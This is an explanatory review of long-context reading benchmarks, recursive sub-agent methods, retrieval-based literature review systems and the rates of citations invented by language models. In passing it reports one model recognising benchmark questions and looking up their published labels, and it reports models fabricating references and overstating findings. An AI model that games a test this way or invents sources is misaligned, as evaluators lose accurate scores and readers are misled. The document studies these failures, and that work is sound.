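The question is how many of the messages are spam. No message contains the answer, which is three, so the model has to classify each message and keep a tally. A message takes about 57 tokens with its date and sender, so a text of 128,000 tokens holds more than 2,000. Other questions are about a particular sender or changes over time. The second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Its questions are about totals, such as the number of dice rolls, that fans had counted by hand.

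For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error. If the correct answer is three, answering four earns 0.75 and answering five earns 0.56. This is strict for large counts. An answer of 990 when the truth is 1,000 earns about 0.06, although that error would hardly matter in a literature review.

Bertsch and colleagues report these average scores, in percent, with lengths in tokens:

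| Model | Short texts, 8,000 | Short texts, 32,000 | Short texts, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |

When Bertsch and colleagues released the Oolong benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro has since passed 50% at that length, but newer models are not always better. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 72% at 10,000 tokens, 60% at 40,000 and 48% at 320,000, where random guessing would score 16%. With only 30 questions at each length, differences of a few points mean little. On RULER, which mostly tests whether a model can find hidden passages, GPT-5.4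 scored between 93% and 95% at every length. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below 20% on one of Oolong's question sets at the longest inputs, which ran to a million tokens. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or other models from the last few months, which may do better.

The models can classify the messages. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every item, scores on short texts rose by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right items and adding them up. Some failures were unanswered questions. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and declined the rest, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions at that length because it ran out of reasoning tokens before answering. A model that managed its effort better could score much higher without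 reading more accurately.

Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and let it look up passages from the transcripts in up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower this way than when it read the whole text. A search engine is good at finding passages that resemble the question, but counting requires every relevant passage, including those that resemble the question only slightly.

### Dividing the reading among sub-agents

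Since models count well in short texts and badly in long ones, an obvious remedy is to cut the text up. A recursive language model does this in four steps:

1. The system stores the text outside the model's window. The model sees only how long the text is, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The model writes a small program that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece, with an instruction, to another copy of the model or to a cheaper one.
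3. Each copy reads its piece in a fresh window and returns a short answer, which the program stores.
4. The model counts or compares the stored answers with more code, or sends them to further copies, until it can answer the question.

For 100 drug trials, the instruction might be to state whether each trial found a rise in the marker and in which patients. A hundred replies of a line or two fit easily into one window, and ordinary code can count them without error.

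Zhang and colleagues used this method, with GPT-5-mini reading the pieces, to raise GPT-5's score on Oolong at 131,000 tokens from 44% to 56%. On the task about pairs, the score rose from 0.1% to 58%, and to 76% when copies could call further copies up to three levels deep. The average cost of an Oolong question rose from 14 to 43 cents. The system also correctly answered 91% of questions about collections of 1,000 documents, which were far too large for GPT-5's window. A coding agent that could keep the documents in a file did slightly better, at 94%. The benefit may therefore come more from keeping the text out of the window than from the recursion.

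*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for GPT-5 to answer the same 199 Oolong questions about short texts, with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

| How GPT-5 read the text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Everything at once | 59% |
| Recursive language model | 64% |
| Coding agent that searches the text with scripts | 72% |
| Coding agent that gives the entries to sub-agents | 81% |

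Lumer and colleagues built and tested the version with sub-agents, and took the other scores from earlier work by Cao and colleagues. The coding agent mostly sorted entries by matching word patterns, so it could miss entries with unusual wording. The sub-agents could read each entry for its meaning and also run searches and code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the sub-agent version scored 90%. The inputs averaged 629,000 tokens, more than twice what GPT-5 can take in, so the 59% reflects the size of its context window as well as how well it reads.

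Sandlund trained Qwen3.6 35B, a fairly small open model, to divide a text among copies of itself that could each hold at most 8,000 tokens. On texts of 40,000 tokens or more, it scored between 46% and 56% on Oolong, close to GPT-5.4 reading the whole text at once, though GPT-5.4 was ahead at three of the four lengths. The models Sandlund tried without this training divided the work badly. Some passed the whole question to a sub-agent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many sub-agents that a 100-question test used up $300 of credit, and it still overcounted.

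Deeper division is not always better either. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the recursive method with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion produced redundant calls, long delays and a surge in tokens.

### What merging loses

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that each copy in a recursive model returns only its answer to the copy that called it. The calling copy therefore can't use anything the answers omit when it combines them. Suppose four sub-agents each read a quarter of the trials and report the three most common side effects. In each quarter, nausea appears 8 times, and three side effects found only in that quarter appear 10 times each. Nausea is the most common side effect overall, with 32 reports, but no sub-agent mentions it because it ranks fourth in every quarter.

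Sandlund's model made this kind of mistake when finding the most common words in a text. It chose a way of combining the results that dropped information, and its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. When searching for a single hidden passage, where merging matters little, it scored 100% at every length.

Merging reports from sub-agents can also lose connections between findings. If the drug study and the age study go to different sub-agents, neither has the information to tell that one limits the other. The main model can make the connection only if the report on the age study mentions age, which depends on whether the instruction asked for it. A person reading both papers might notice the condition without looking for it, but a sub-agent with a narrow instruction may leave it out of its report.

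Reading every pair of papers together takes much more reading than going through each paper once. If a system reads 100 papers in ten batches of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs share a batch. Covering every pair this way means combining each batch with every other one, which takes 45 sessions of 20 papers, or nine times as much reading as a single pass. This is expensive at current prices. *PEEK* (2026) used GPT-5.5 for only one of its analyses because the model cost too much to run over millions of tokens, at $5 per million input tokens. At that price, one pass over a field of 5,000 papers costs about $250. Covering every pair in windows that hold 100 papers means combining each of 100 batches of 50 with every other one, which takes 4,950 full windows and costs nearly $25,000. Both figures are for a single question and exclude the model's output, though developers often charge less for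 text that a model has already processed.

Small errors also add up. In Lumer and colleagues' system, sub-agents answered 87% to 89% of questions about labels, senders and comparisons correctly, but averaged 69% on numerical questions, where an answer that is off by one loses a quarter of the score. Sandlund also found that mistakes in classifying and merging compound as the text grows, and more so with repeated hand-overs.

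Keeping the original text available can limit the losses. Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, replaces older material with summaries, each linked to the full text, which a sub-agent can reopen. It also processes each item in a long list with a separate model call and does the counting with ordinary code. Using Claude Opus 4.6, Volt averaged 74.8% on an Oolong question set, compared with 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The links help only if the model detects that a summary may be incomplete.

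In one run of the same experiment, Opus 4.6 recognised the test questions and matched all 3,182 of them to a published dataset that gives the labels. Ehrlich and Blackman removed such cases from both agents' scores, but could not do so for the model working alone because they had no record of its reasoning. A model reading famous papers may similarly repeat what it learned about them in training instead of reading the copies in its context.

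### Memories of 100 million tokens

A context window large enough to hold a field's whole literature would remove the need to divide the text, but the computation grows quickly with length. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Developers have found forms of attention that need less computation, and some advertise windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens. However, the advertised size is a poor guide to how well a model reads. Meta announced Llama 4 Scout with a window of 10 million tokens, but in Roig's test its accuracy fell from 68% at 32,000 tokens to 46% at 200,000, which is 2% of the advertised length.

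*MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that can draw on 100 million tokens using two graphics processors. That is about 10,000 papers, twice as many as in a field of 5,000. The model processes every document separately in advance and compresses each run of 64 tokens into a single averaged record. It then compares each question with all these records and attends only to the 16 most relevant documents. It can also load their original text and select again, which helps with questions that need a chain of facts. Without repeated selection, an earlier version's score was 19% lower on one set of such questions.

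On questions drawn from web searches, the score of Chen and colleagues' model fell only from 4.02 to 3.67 out of 5 as its memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. The standard model they started from dropped below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens. This is a real advance in finding information. Chen and colleagues also trained the search and the answering together, whereas most systems add a separate search engine to a finished model.

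But it is still retrieval, carried out inside the model. Each round of selection leaves all but a few documents unread, so the model could answer a question about one trial among 10,000 papers but could not count how many of those papers found a benefit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model also struggles when the evidence lies in several documents that depend closely on one another, as the drug study, the marker study and the age study do.

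## Searching for papers and writing a review from them

Most products use a search engine separate from the model that writes the answer. OpenScholar is easy to study because its makers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have released the model, the search index and the data, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). They first described it in November 2024 and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. It runs on language models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, so its scores are out of date, but newer systems still copy its steps.

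### From 45 million papers to ten passages

OpenScholar prepares its store of papers before anyone asks a question. It cuts each paper into blocks of 250 words and attaches the paper's title to every block, so a passage about an effect that disappears after age 60 still includes a clue to which drug it concerns. This gives about 236 million passages, though the count varies slightly between versions of the OpenScholar paper. A small neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with texts on similar subjects placed close together.

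When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

Here q is the question and p is the passage. In practice, vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a readable meaning. Suppose instead that they have only three, which stand for the drug, the disease and old age, and that the question "Does the drug protect a 70-year-old from the disease?" has the vector (0.6, 0.7, 0.4).

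| Passage | Drug | Disease | Old age | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial of a different drug against the disease, in old patients | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Age study | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Marker study | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Drug study | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The top-ranked passage is about the wrong drug. Each paper the answer depends on matches only part of the question, and in a real document store dozens of passages like the top one could rank above these papers.

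OpenScholar takes the nearest 100 passages and adds candidates from two other sources. The language model turns the question into keywords, and Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, returns ten papers for each keyword, ranked by citations. A web search restricted to academic sites adds up to ten more papers.

A second network, the re-ranker, then reads the question together with each candidate and scores the candidate's relevance. This is more accurate than comparing vectors, because the network could detect that a trial tested a different drug. It is also much slower, since running it on the whole store would take 236 million readings per question, whereas the encoder does nearly all its work in advance. The system raises the scores of highly cited papers, allows at most three passages from any one paper, and passes the best ten to the model that writes the answer, or five for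 questions about a single paper.

Of the steps that Asai and colleagues tried removing, re-ranking made the largest difference. With GPT-4o as the writer, removing re-ranking lowered the correctness score on computer science questions from 57.7 to 52.4. Citation F1, which combines how many statements have adequate citations with how many citations are apt, fell from 39.5 to 22.9. But the re-ranker still judges each passage separately. The marker study mentions neither the drug nor old age, and its score doesn't reflect that it becomes important once somebody has read the drug study.

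### Drafting, criticism and further search

The model writes a first draft with a citation marker for each passage it uses. It then writes up to three sentences of criticism, for example that the draft covers results from only one type of task. If something is missing, it also writes a new query, and the system searches again and adds what it finds. The model revises the draft for each criticism in turn. Finally, it checks that every claim that needs support has a citation, and adds any that are missing. This last step is a weaker safeguard than writing each sentence from the evidence, because it looks for support for sentences already written.

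Criticism helped the larger model more. Without it, the GPT-4o version lost 2.6 points of correctness and 8.5 points of citation F1. The version built on a model with 8 billion weights lost almost nothing in correctness, and its citations improved slightly. Revision can also make a draft worse. When Asai and colleagues generated training examples with the same procedure, a model that compared first and final drafts rated the first higher about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

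Such a system could begin to integrate the literature by searching further based on what it has read. After reading that the drug raises a marker, it could search for what the marker does. But OpenScholar writes all its criticisms at once, after the first draft, so a discovery made in one extra search cannot lead to another. A deep research agent does not have this limit, and Ai2 has continued the work with DR Tulu, a model that searches over many steps.

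### How experts judged the answers

Asai and colleagues built a test set, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Of these, 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience have no reference answers, so they can be used to test citations but not whether an answer is right. Another 100 questions, in computer science, have lists of what a good answer should contain. Experts wrote full answers to the remaining 108, spending an average of 56 minutes on each.

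For each question in the test, two experts searched the web for the key ingredients of the answer and recorded quotations from sources to support each one. Questions had 4.4 ingredients on average. A system can retrieve any ingredient that a source already states, even when the whole answer draws on several papers. The ingredients make up only 60% of the score, and the rest depends on general qualities such as length and the use of citations and excerpts.

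For the 108 questions with full answers, 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers compared the systems' answers with the experts' answers. None judged a question they had written.

| System | Preferred to the expert | Tie | Expert preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| OpenScholar with the 8-billion-weight model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% |

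The judges liked OpenScholar's answers mostly for their broader coverage, but the answers were also longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) gives averages of 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions, against 424 for the experts. To test whether length explained the preference, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers on 50 of the questions to about 333 words. Judges preferred the short versions or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full versions, so length explains little of the result.

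Accuracy is harder to infer from these preferences. Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have attended more to overall writing quality than to the accuracy of facts and citations. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The experts compared with the system had also worked for only an hour, far less time than a published review takes.

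In the 2024 version, Asai and colleagues did not claim that systems like theirs could do all the work of synthesis. According to *Computer science* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the *Nature* version, they now emphasise that such systems cannot do so.

### Why ten passages favour retrieval

Ten passages of 250 words come to 2,500 words, about a third of a typical paper, and they come from at most ten papers. Even if three further searches each added ten passages, the model writing the review would receive parts of no more than 40 papers. *Automating the practice of science*, a 2025 perspective article, argues that people can fit a few hundred articles into a review, while language models might synthesise thousands or millions. A system like OpenScholar searches millions of articles but synthesises fewer than a person does.

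Searching for papers and writing a review from them works well when a passage somewhere states the answer, and badly when the evidence is spread thinly across many papers. Suppose that 400 trials each gave a drug to 100 people and a placebo to another 100, and that the drug doubles the risk of a liver injury from 1% to 2%. A typical trial would record two cases against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 400 together would record about 800 against 400, which chance would almost never produce. A system that retrieved only ten of the trials would have about 20 cases against 10, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in ten. Even then, the retrieved passages would have to include the injury counts. If someone has already pooled the trials, the system may find the sentence that reports the result and answer correctly, but it will have retrieved the answer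 rather than integrated the trials itself.

Giving the writing model more passages did not solve the problem in 2024. The standard Llama 3.1 8B improved when the number of passages rose from five to ten but got worse beyond that, although its context window could hold far more. A version trained for the task performed steadily with up to 20. Current models can read a hundred papers at once, so a system built today need not stop at ten passages, but it still has to choose which papers to read.

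### Which papers the search misses and favours

OpenScholar favours highly cited papers in both its keyword search and its re-ranking. Citations are a reasonable sign of importance, but they take years to accumulate, so a new paper that corrects a famous older one is at a disadvantage. In the drug example, the age study would probably have fewer citations than the drug study it qualifies. The store also contains only open-access papers. The judges found that some papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less representative than others it could have used.

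Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Knowledge Model*, roughly measured how much an ordinary search misses. They used a public benchmark of 279 scientific claims and looked for papers that support or contradict each one. The benchmark's standard search system, allowed 50 papers per claim, found 443 of 1,125 known pairs of claim and paper (39%). It found a larger share of the contradicting papers (47%) than of the supporting ones (34%), so it did not simply favor supporting papers.

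The true share is probably lower. People had identified 460 of the pairs. This search or Huang and colleagues' own system found the other 665, and two models then accepted them. A relevant paper that both searches missed and no earlier annotator had seen therefore doesn't count against either search.

### Extracting claims before anyone asks

A system that reads every paper in advance and stores what each one claims doesn't have to choose passages by their resemblance to the question. This takes a lot of reading, but the system does it only once instead of rereading the whole field for every question.

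Huang and colleagues' Large Knowledge Model does this for about 1.4 billion claims from across the sciences. For each paper, a language model identifies the question and the conclusions, reconstructs the steps from the evidence to each conclusion, and notes weak points in the argument. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense outside its paragraph, and links it to its source. The system extracted twelve such chains of reasoning from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also recorded four weak points in that paper, including that the translation results come from single runs.

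On the 279 claims, this store found 818 of the 1,125 pairs, compared with 443 for the standard search. But it ranked them less well, scoring 0.54 against the standard search's 0.72 on a measure that gives 1 when the first relevant paper tops the list, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. It placed 278 of the 818 pairs below twentieth, so a writer that reads only ten papers would miss them. A better search therefore helps little unless the system also reads more.

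Huang and colleagues tested written answers by giving GPT-4o the same ten papers with and without the extracted reasoning of the top three. The reasoning raised citation F1 by about five points on both groups of questions they tried. They also had GPT-5.4 answer questions in chemistry, medicine and general science. The store raised accuracy by 4 to 15 points over no search, but an ordinary commercial search for papers achieved most of that gain. The store beat the commercial search by 1.3 points in chemistry, 2.3 points in general science and one question in medicine.

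*From Papers to Mechanisms* describes a narrower store of 26,648 mechanisms from 13,689 papers on flexible sensors made from conductive fibres. Each mechanism is a path from a material to a sensor, a signal and a finished system. If a paper doesn't report one of these four stages, the builders leave it blank instead of letting a model guess. They also discard any excerpt that doesn't match the source text. Averaged over ten language models, the store raised correctness on 300 questions by 54.4 points over answering without search and by 26.9 points over web search. But the web search was limited to three queries and four sources per question, and several questions included the title of the relevant paper. The result therefore shows how well the models use evidence once the system has found the right paper. The system also gives the model at most four papers at a time, so the model can combine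 a few mechanisms but not survey the field.

Passage search cannot, even in principle, show how a field has received a particular paper, because each critic wrote separately and no passage contains all the criticisms. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) address this problem using 127 papers on labelling objects in 3D scans. They had a language model read every paragraph in which one paper discusses another and record whether the citing paper criticises the other, adopts its method, compares results with it or mentions it neutrally. A program can then use the resulting 8,260 labelled claims to list all the criticisms of one paper. The labels agreed well with a human check of 150 cases, with an average F1 of 0.89.

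This comes closer to integration than passage search does, since the answer depends on dozens of papers and no single one contains it. But the labels limit which questions the store can answer. A store that records criticism and adoption can't show whether a method's critics mostly tested it on small datasets, unless the extracted text happens to include that. The collection also favors famous papers, because Ding and colleagues built it from ten core papers and the most cited works connected to each.

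### How the agents of 2025 scored

Ai2 also built AstaBench, a set of more than 2,400 problems that covers much of scientific work. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested 57 agents on it and gave many of them the same search tools, so that a good score would not simply reflect access to better sources. Five of its eleven tests concern the literature. These are the best scores out of 100:

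| Task | Problems | Best agent | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the set of papers that fit a description | 267 | Asta Paper Finder | 39.7 |
| Find the paper that answers a biology question | 75 | Asta Paper Finder | 90.7 |
| Answer a biology question from full papers | 75 | GPT-5 in a simple search loop | 82.7 |
| Write a long answer to a computer science question | 100 | Asta Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.9 |
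| Build a comparison table for a review | 100 | Asta v0 | 42.9 |

These agents use models that are more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better. The agents could usually find one paper that answers a question, but did badly at finding all the relevant papers, which a reviewer needs to do. In the table task, the agents were given the papers and still recovered only about 43% of what the reference tables contain. Each cell of such a table typically comes from one paper, so part of the difficulty arises before the agents have to draw conclusions across papers.

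The high scores for long answers may not reflect much reasoning across papers. Bragg and colleagues found that the three best tools led mainly because of their citations. Asta Scholar QA also scored 87.7 with the cheap model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.9 with GPT-5, at about nine times the cost. If the task depended heavily on reasoning across papers, the stronger model should have scored higher. But Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did no better because it was tuned for simple loops of searching and reading and adapts less well to fixed pipelines. OpenScholar's small model scored 58.0 on this test, which grew out of the computer science part of OpenScholar's own test set.

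### Summaries broader than their sources

A system that finds the right papers can still leave out the conditions on their results. For example, if a study found that a drug raised a marker in patients under 60, a summary might report only that the drug raises the marker. That summary is close to the original but gives the wrong answer for a 70-year-old.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most models stated results more broadly than the sources did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio between the percentages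 is smaller. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not have gone away since. However, all ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

Overgeneralisation matters more in a system that summarises in stages. Suppose a model drops a limiting condition 26% of the time, the lowest of the three reported rates of overgeneralisation. If one model call extracts a claim from a paper and another summarises the extracted claims, the condition survives both steps only about 55% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Huang and colleagues checked 3,904 items extracted from 100 papers and found that under 1% were invented, but they did not measure what the extraction left out.

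Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models specifically for this fault and lowering their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. In the test of the sensor store, 80 of the 300 questions required the model to separate what a paper demonstrated from what it only proposed. The store keeps the original wording of each excerpt, so a reader who doubts a summary can look for the missing condition without opening the paper.

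## Fabricated and unsupported citations

A reader who doubts a summary can check it only if the citation leads to the source. A language model may cite a paper that doesn't exist, or a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

### References written from memory

A model that answers from its weights has no list of papers to look through, so it writes a reference as it writes anything else, choosing each token to fit the ones before. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines a reference that a model produced in a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The reference looks plausible because Schleider has published on single-session therapy for teenagers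 and has written papers with the other two. The volume number also matches the year, the page numbers fit the volume, and the DOI, the identifier that publishers give each article, starts like the journal's others.

A model can learn each part of a reference from many texts, which show who works on what, which words titles use and how a journal numbers its articles. But the exact combination comes from a single record, and a model retains little of a record that appears in few training texts. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of six parts right, and the errors are independent, the whole reference will be right only 53% of the time.

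Models should therefore do better on subjects their training data covers more fully, and they do. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own test of ten models, every one invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work. None gave a formal reference in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any, so asking for references prompts models to invent them. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), training on human feedback can make this problem worse, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers.

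### How search changes the failure

Specialised literature search tools rarely invent a paper, because the model doesn't write the references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical design. The system retrieves papers from an index and gives each a label, such as R1 or R2. The model drafts its answer and marks its claims with these labels. An ordinary program then checks that every label in the draft belongs to a retrieved paper, and sends the draft back to the model if one doesn't. Once all the labels pass, the program adds the links and reference details.

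Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real papers with faulty records, such as a missing DOI or the title of another version.

This design guarantees that a cited paper came from the search, so the paper is real as long as the index holds no fake records. It doesn't guarantee that the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose a system retrieves the drug study from the earlier example and cites it for the claim that the drug protects against the disease. The link works and the study is real, but it measured only the marker. A reader would have to open the paper to find the mistake.

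Stricter citation requirements may replace a model's unsupported claims with invalid references. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written from unconstrained prompts had more unsupported claims.

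### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Naser asked ten commercial models, running without search, for references in four fields and looked up all 69,557 in three databases. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave in answers to 100 research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had never recorded it.

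| System | What the test counted | Share invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models without search (Naser) | References | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Eight models with search (Rao and colleagues) | Web links | 4.8% on average |
| OpenAI's deep research agent (Rao and colleagues) | Web links | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent (Rao and colleagues) | Web links | 13.3% |
| Consensus and Undermind (Tay) | References | 0 of 100 |

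The rates for references and for links aren't strictly comparable, since a model can give a false link to a real paper. Naser's rates are probably somewhat too high, because 8 of 75 references that the databases had failed to confirm turned out to be real. The link rates may also be too high, because the Wayback Machine misses some pages that existed.

Rao and colleagues report a pooled rate of 10.7% for the two deep research agents, more than twice the rate for models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the pooled links, so the average mostly reflects that one product. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10.1% were dead, but about two thirds of those had once worked, which suggests that the agent copied them from an outdated search index. For four of OpenAI's models with ordinary search, the archive had no record of any of the dead links, so these models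 may have written addresses from memory even though they could search.

Newer models have not always invented fewer citations. In Naser's test, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, significantly more than early GPT-4o models did.

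The most recent models seem to have largely stopped inventing citations. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article from November 2026, Губайловский reports that Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague reran the prompts behind 50 known quirks of language models on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and that the newest ones hardly ever cited works that don't exist.

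Unsupported claims have been more persistent. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a set of 950 questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 38.2% of cases with search. These rates cover all kinds of false content, so the rate for unsupported citations alone must be lower. Both models are about a year old.

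### Two audits of published papers

Authors check some of what a model gives them, so the rates above don't show how many invented references reach print. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one estimate in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their program scanned 2.47 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). It kept the 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references that carried a PMID, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. It counted a reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of four databases (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). An AI step separated fabricated references from real ones with abbreviated titles.

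The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. In one urology paper, 18 of 30 references were fake. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because clinical guidelines draw on reviews.

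Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, drawn from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The team searched two large databases for titles similar to those in the references and found matches for 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove news articles and other non-academic sources and to correct titles that their software had misread. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that still had no match.

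They didn't treat everything that was still unmatched as fake, because some references had always failed to match, for example when databases don't cover a journal. Instead, they measured how far the unmatched share had risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

fabricated references in a month = all references in that month × rise in the unmatched share

If 1.0% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.3% do now, 13,000 of every million are unmatched and about 3,000 of those are presumably fabricated, though nobody can tell which ones. By August 2025 the actual rise was 0.21 percentage points on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central, 0.39 on arXiv and 1.91 on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The data ended that month, so the team projected the growth to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

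They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Peer reviewers and editors had evidently not checked the reference lists closely.

### Why the totals differ

The audits covered different collections, but that explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 alone contain 8,140 fabricated references. Topaz's team found half as many in the same archive over more than three years.

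The PMID filter probably accounts for much of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues needed only a title. An invented paper has no PMID, so a reference to it passes the filter only if an author or a publisher's software has attached another paper's PMID. Most fabrications would therefore be among the 23% of references that the program dropped.

The two teams also measured false references differently. Topaz's program judged each reference individually. The team tested these judgments on 500 records, but Practical Neurology notes that the test estimated precision and not recall, so it doesn't show how many fabrications the program missed. Zhao and colleagues did not judge individual references. Their total includes any rise in unmatched titles that they couldn't explain otherwise, so it would be too high if researchers had simply begun to cite more obscure journals. To limit this, the team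 compared references to the same venue over time and left out rarely cited venues in PubMed Central. They also counted titles with small differences in wording as matches, which lowers the estimate.

A third count falls between the two. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that seems not to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, compared with the 0.2% of papers that Topaz's team found for 2025. Reporters would probably have found more by checking more than 100. The comparison is rough because the sample covered all subjects, but it suggests that the *Lancet* figure greatly underestimates the whole problem.

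### How well automatic checkers work

Checking that a source exists is easier than checking that it supports a claim. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that tests whether a link works and whether the Wayback Machine has ever recorded it. When three models could call the tool and correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that it had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. For all the models, the tool left 10% to 20% of links undecided, mostly because websites blocked it.

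Naser found two ways to screen references without looking them up. When at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. This filter must favour famous papers, which a reviewer least needs help to find. Naser also trained a small classifier on only the text of the references. Given one real and one invented reference, it would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from a model not used in its training.

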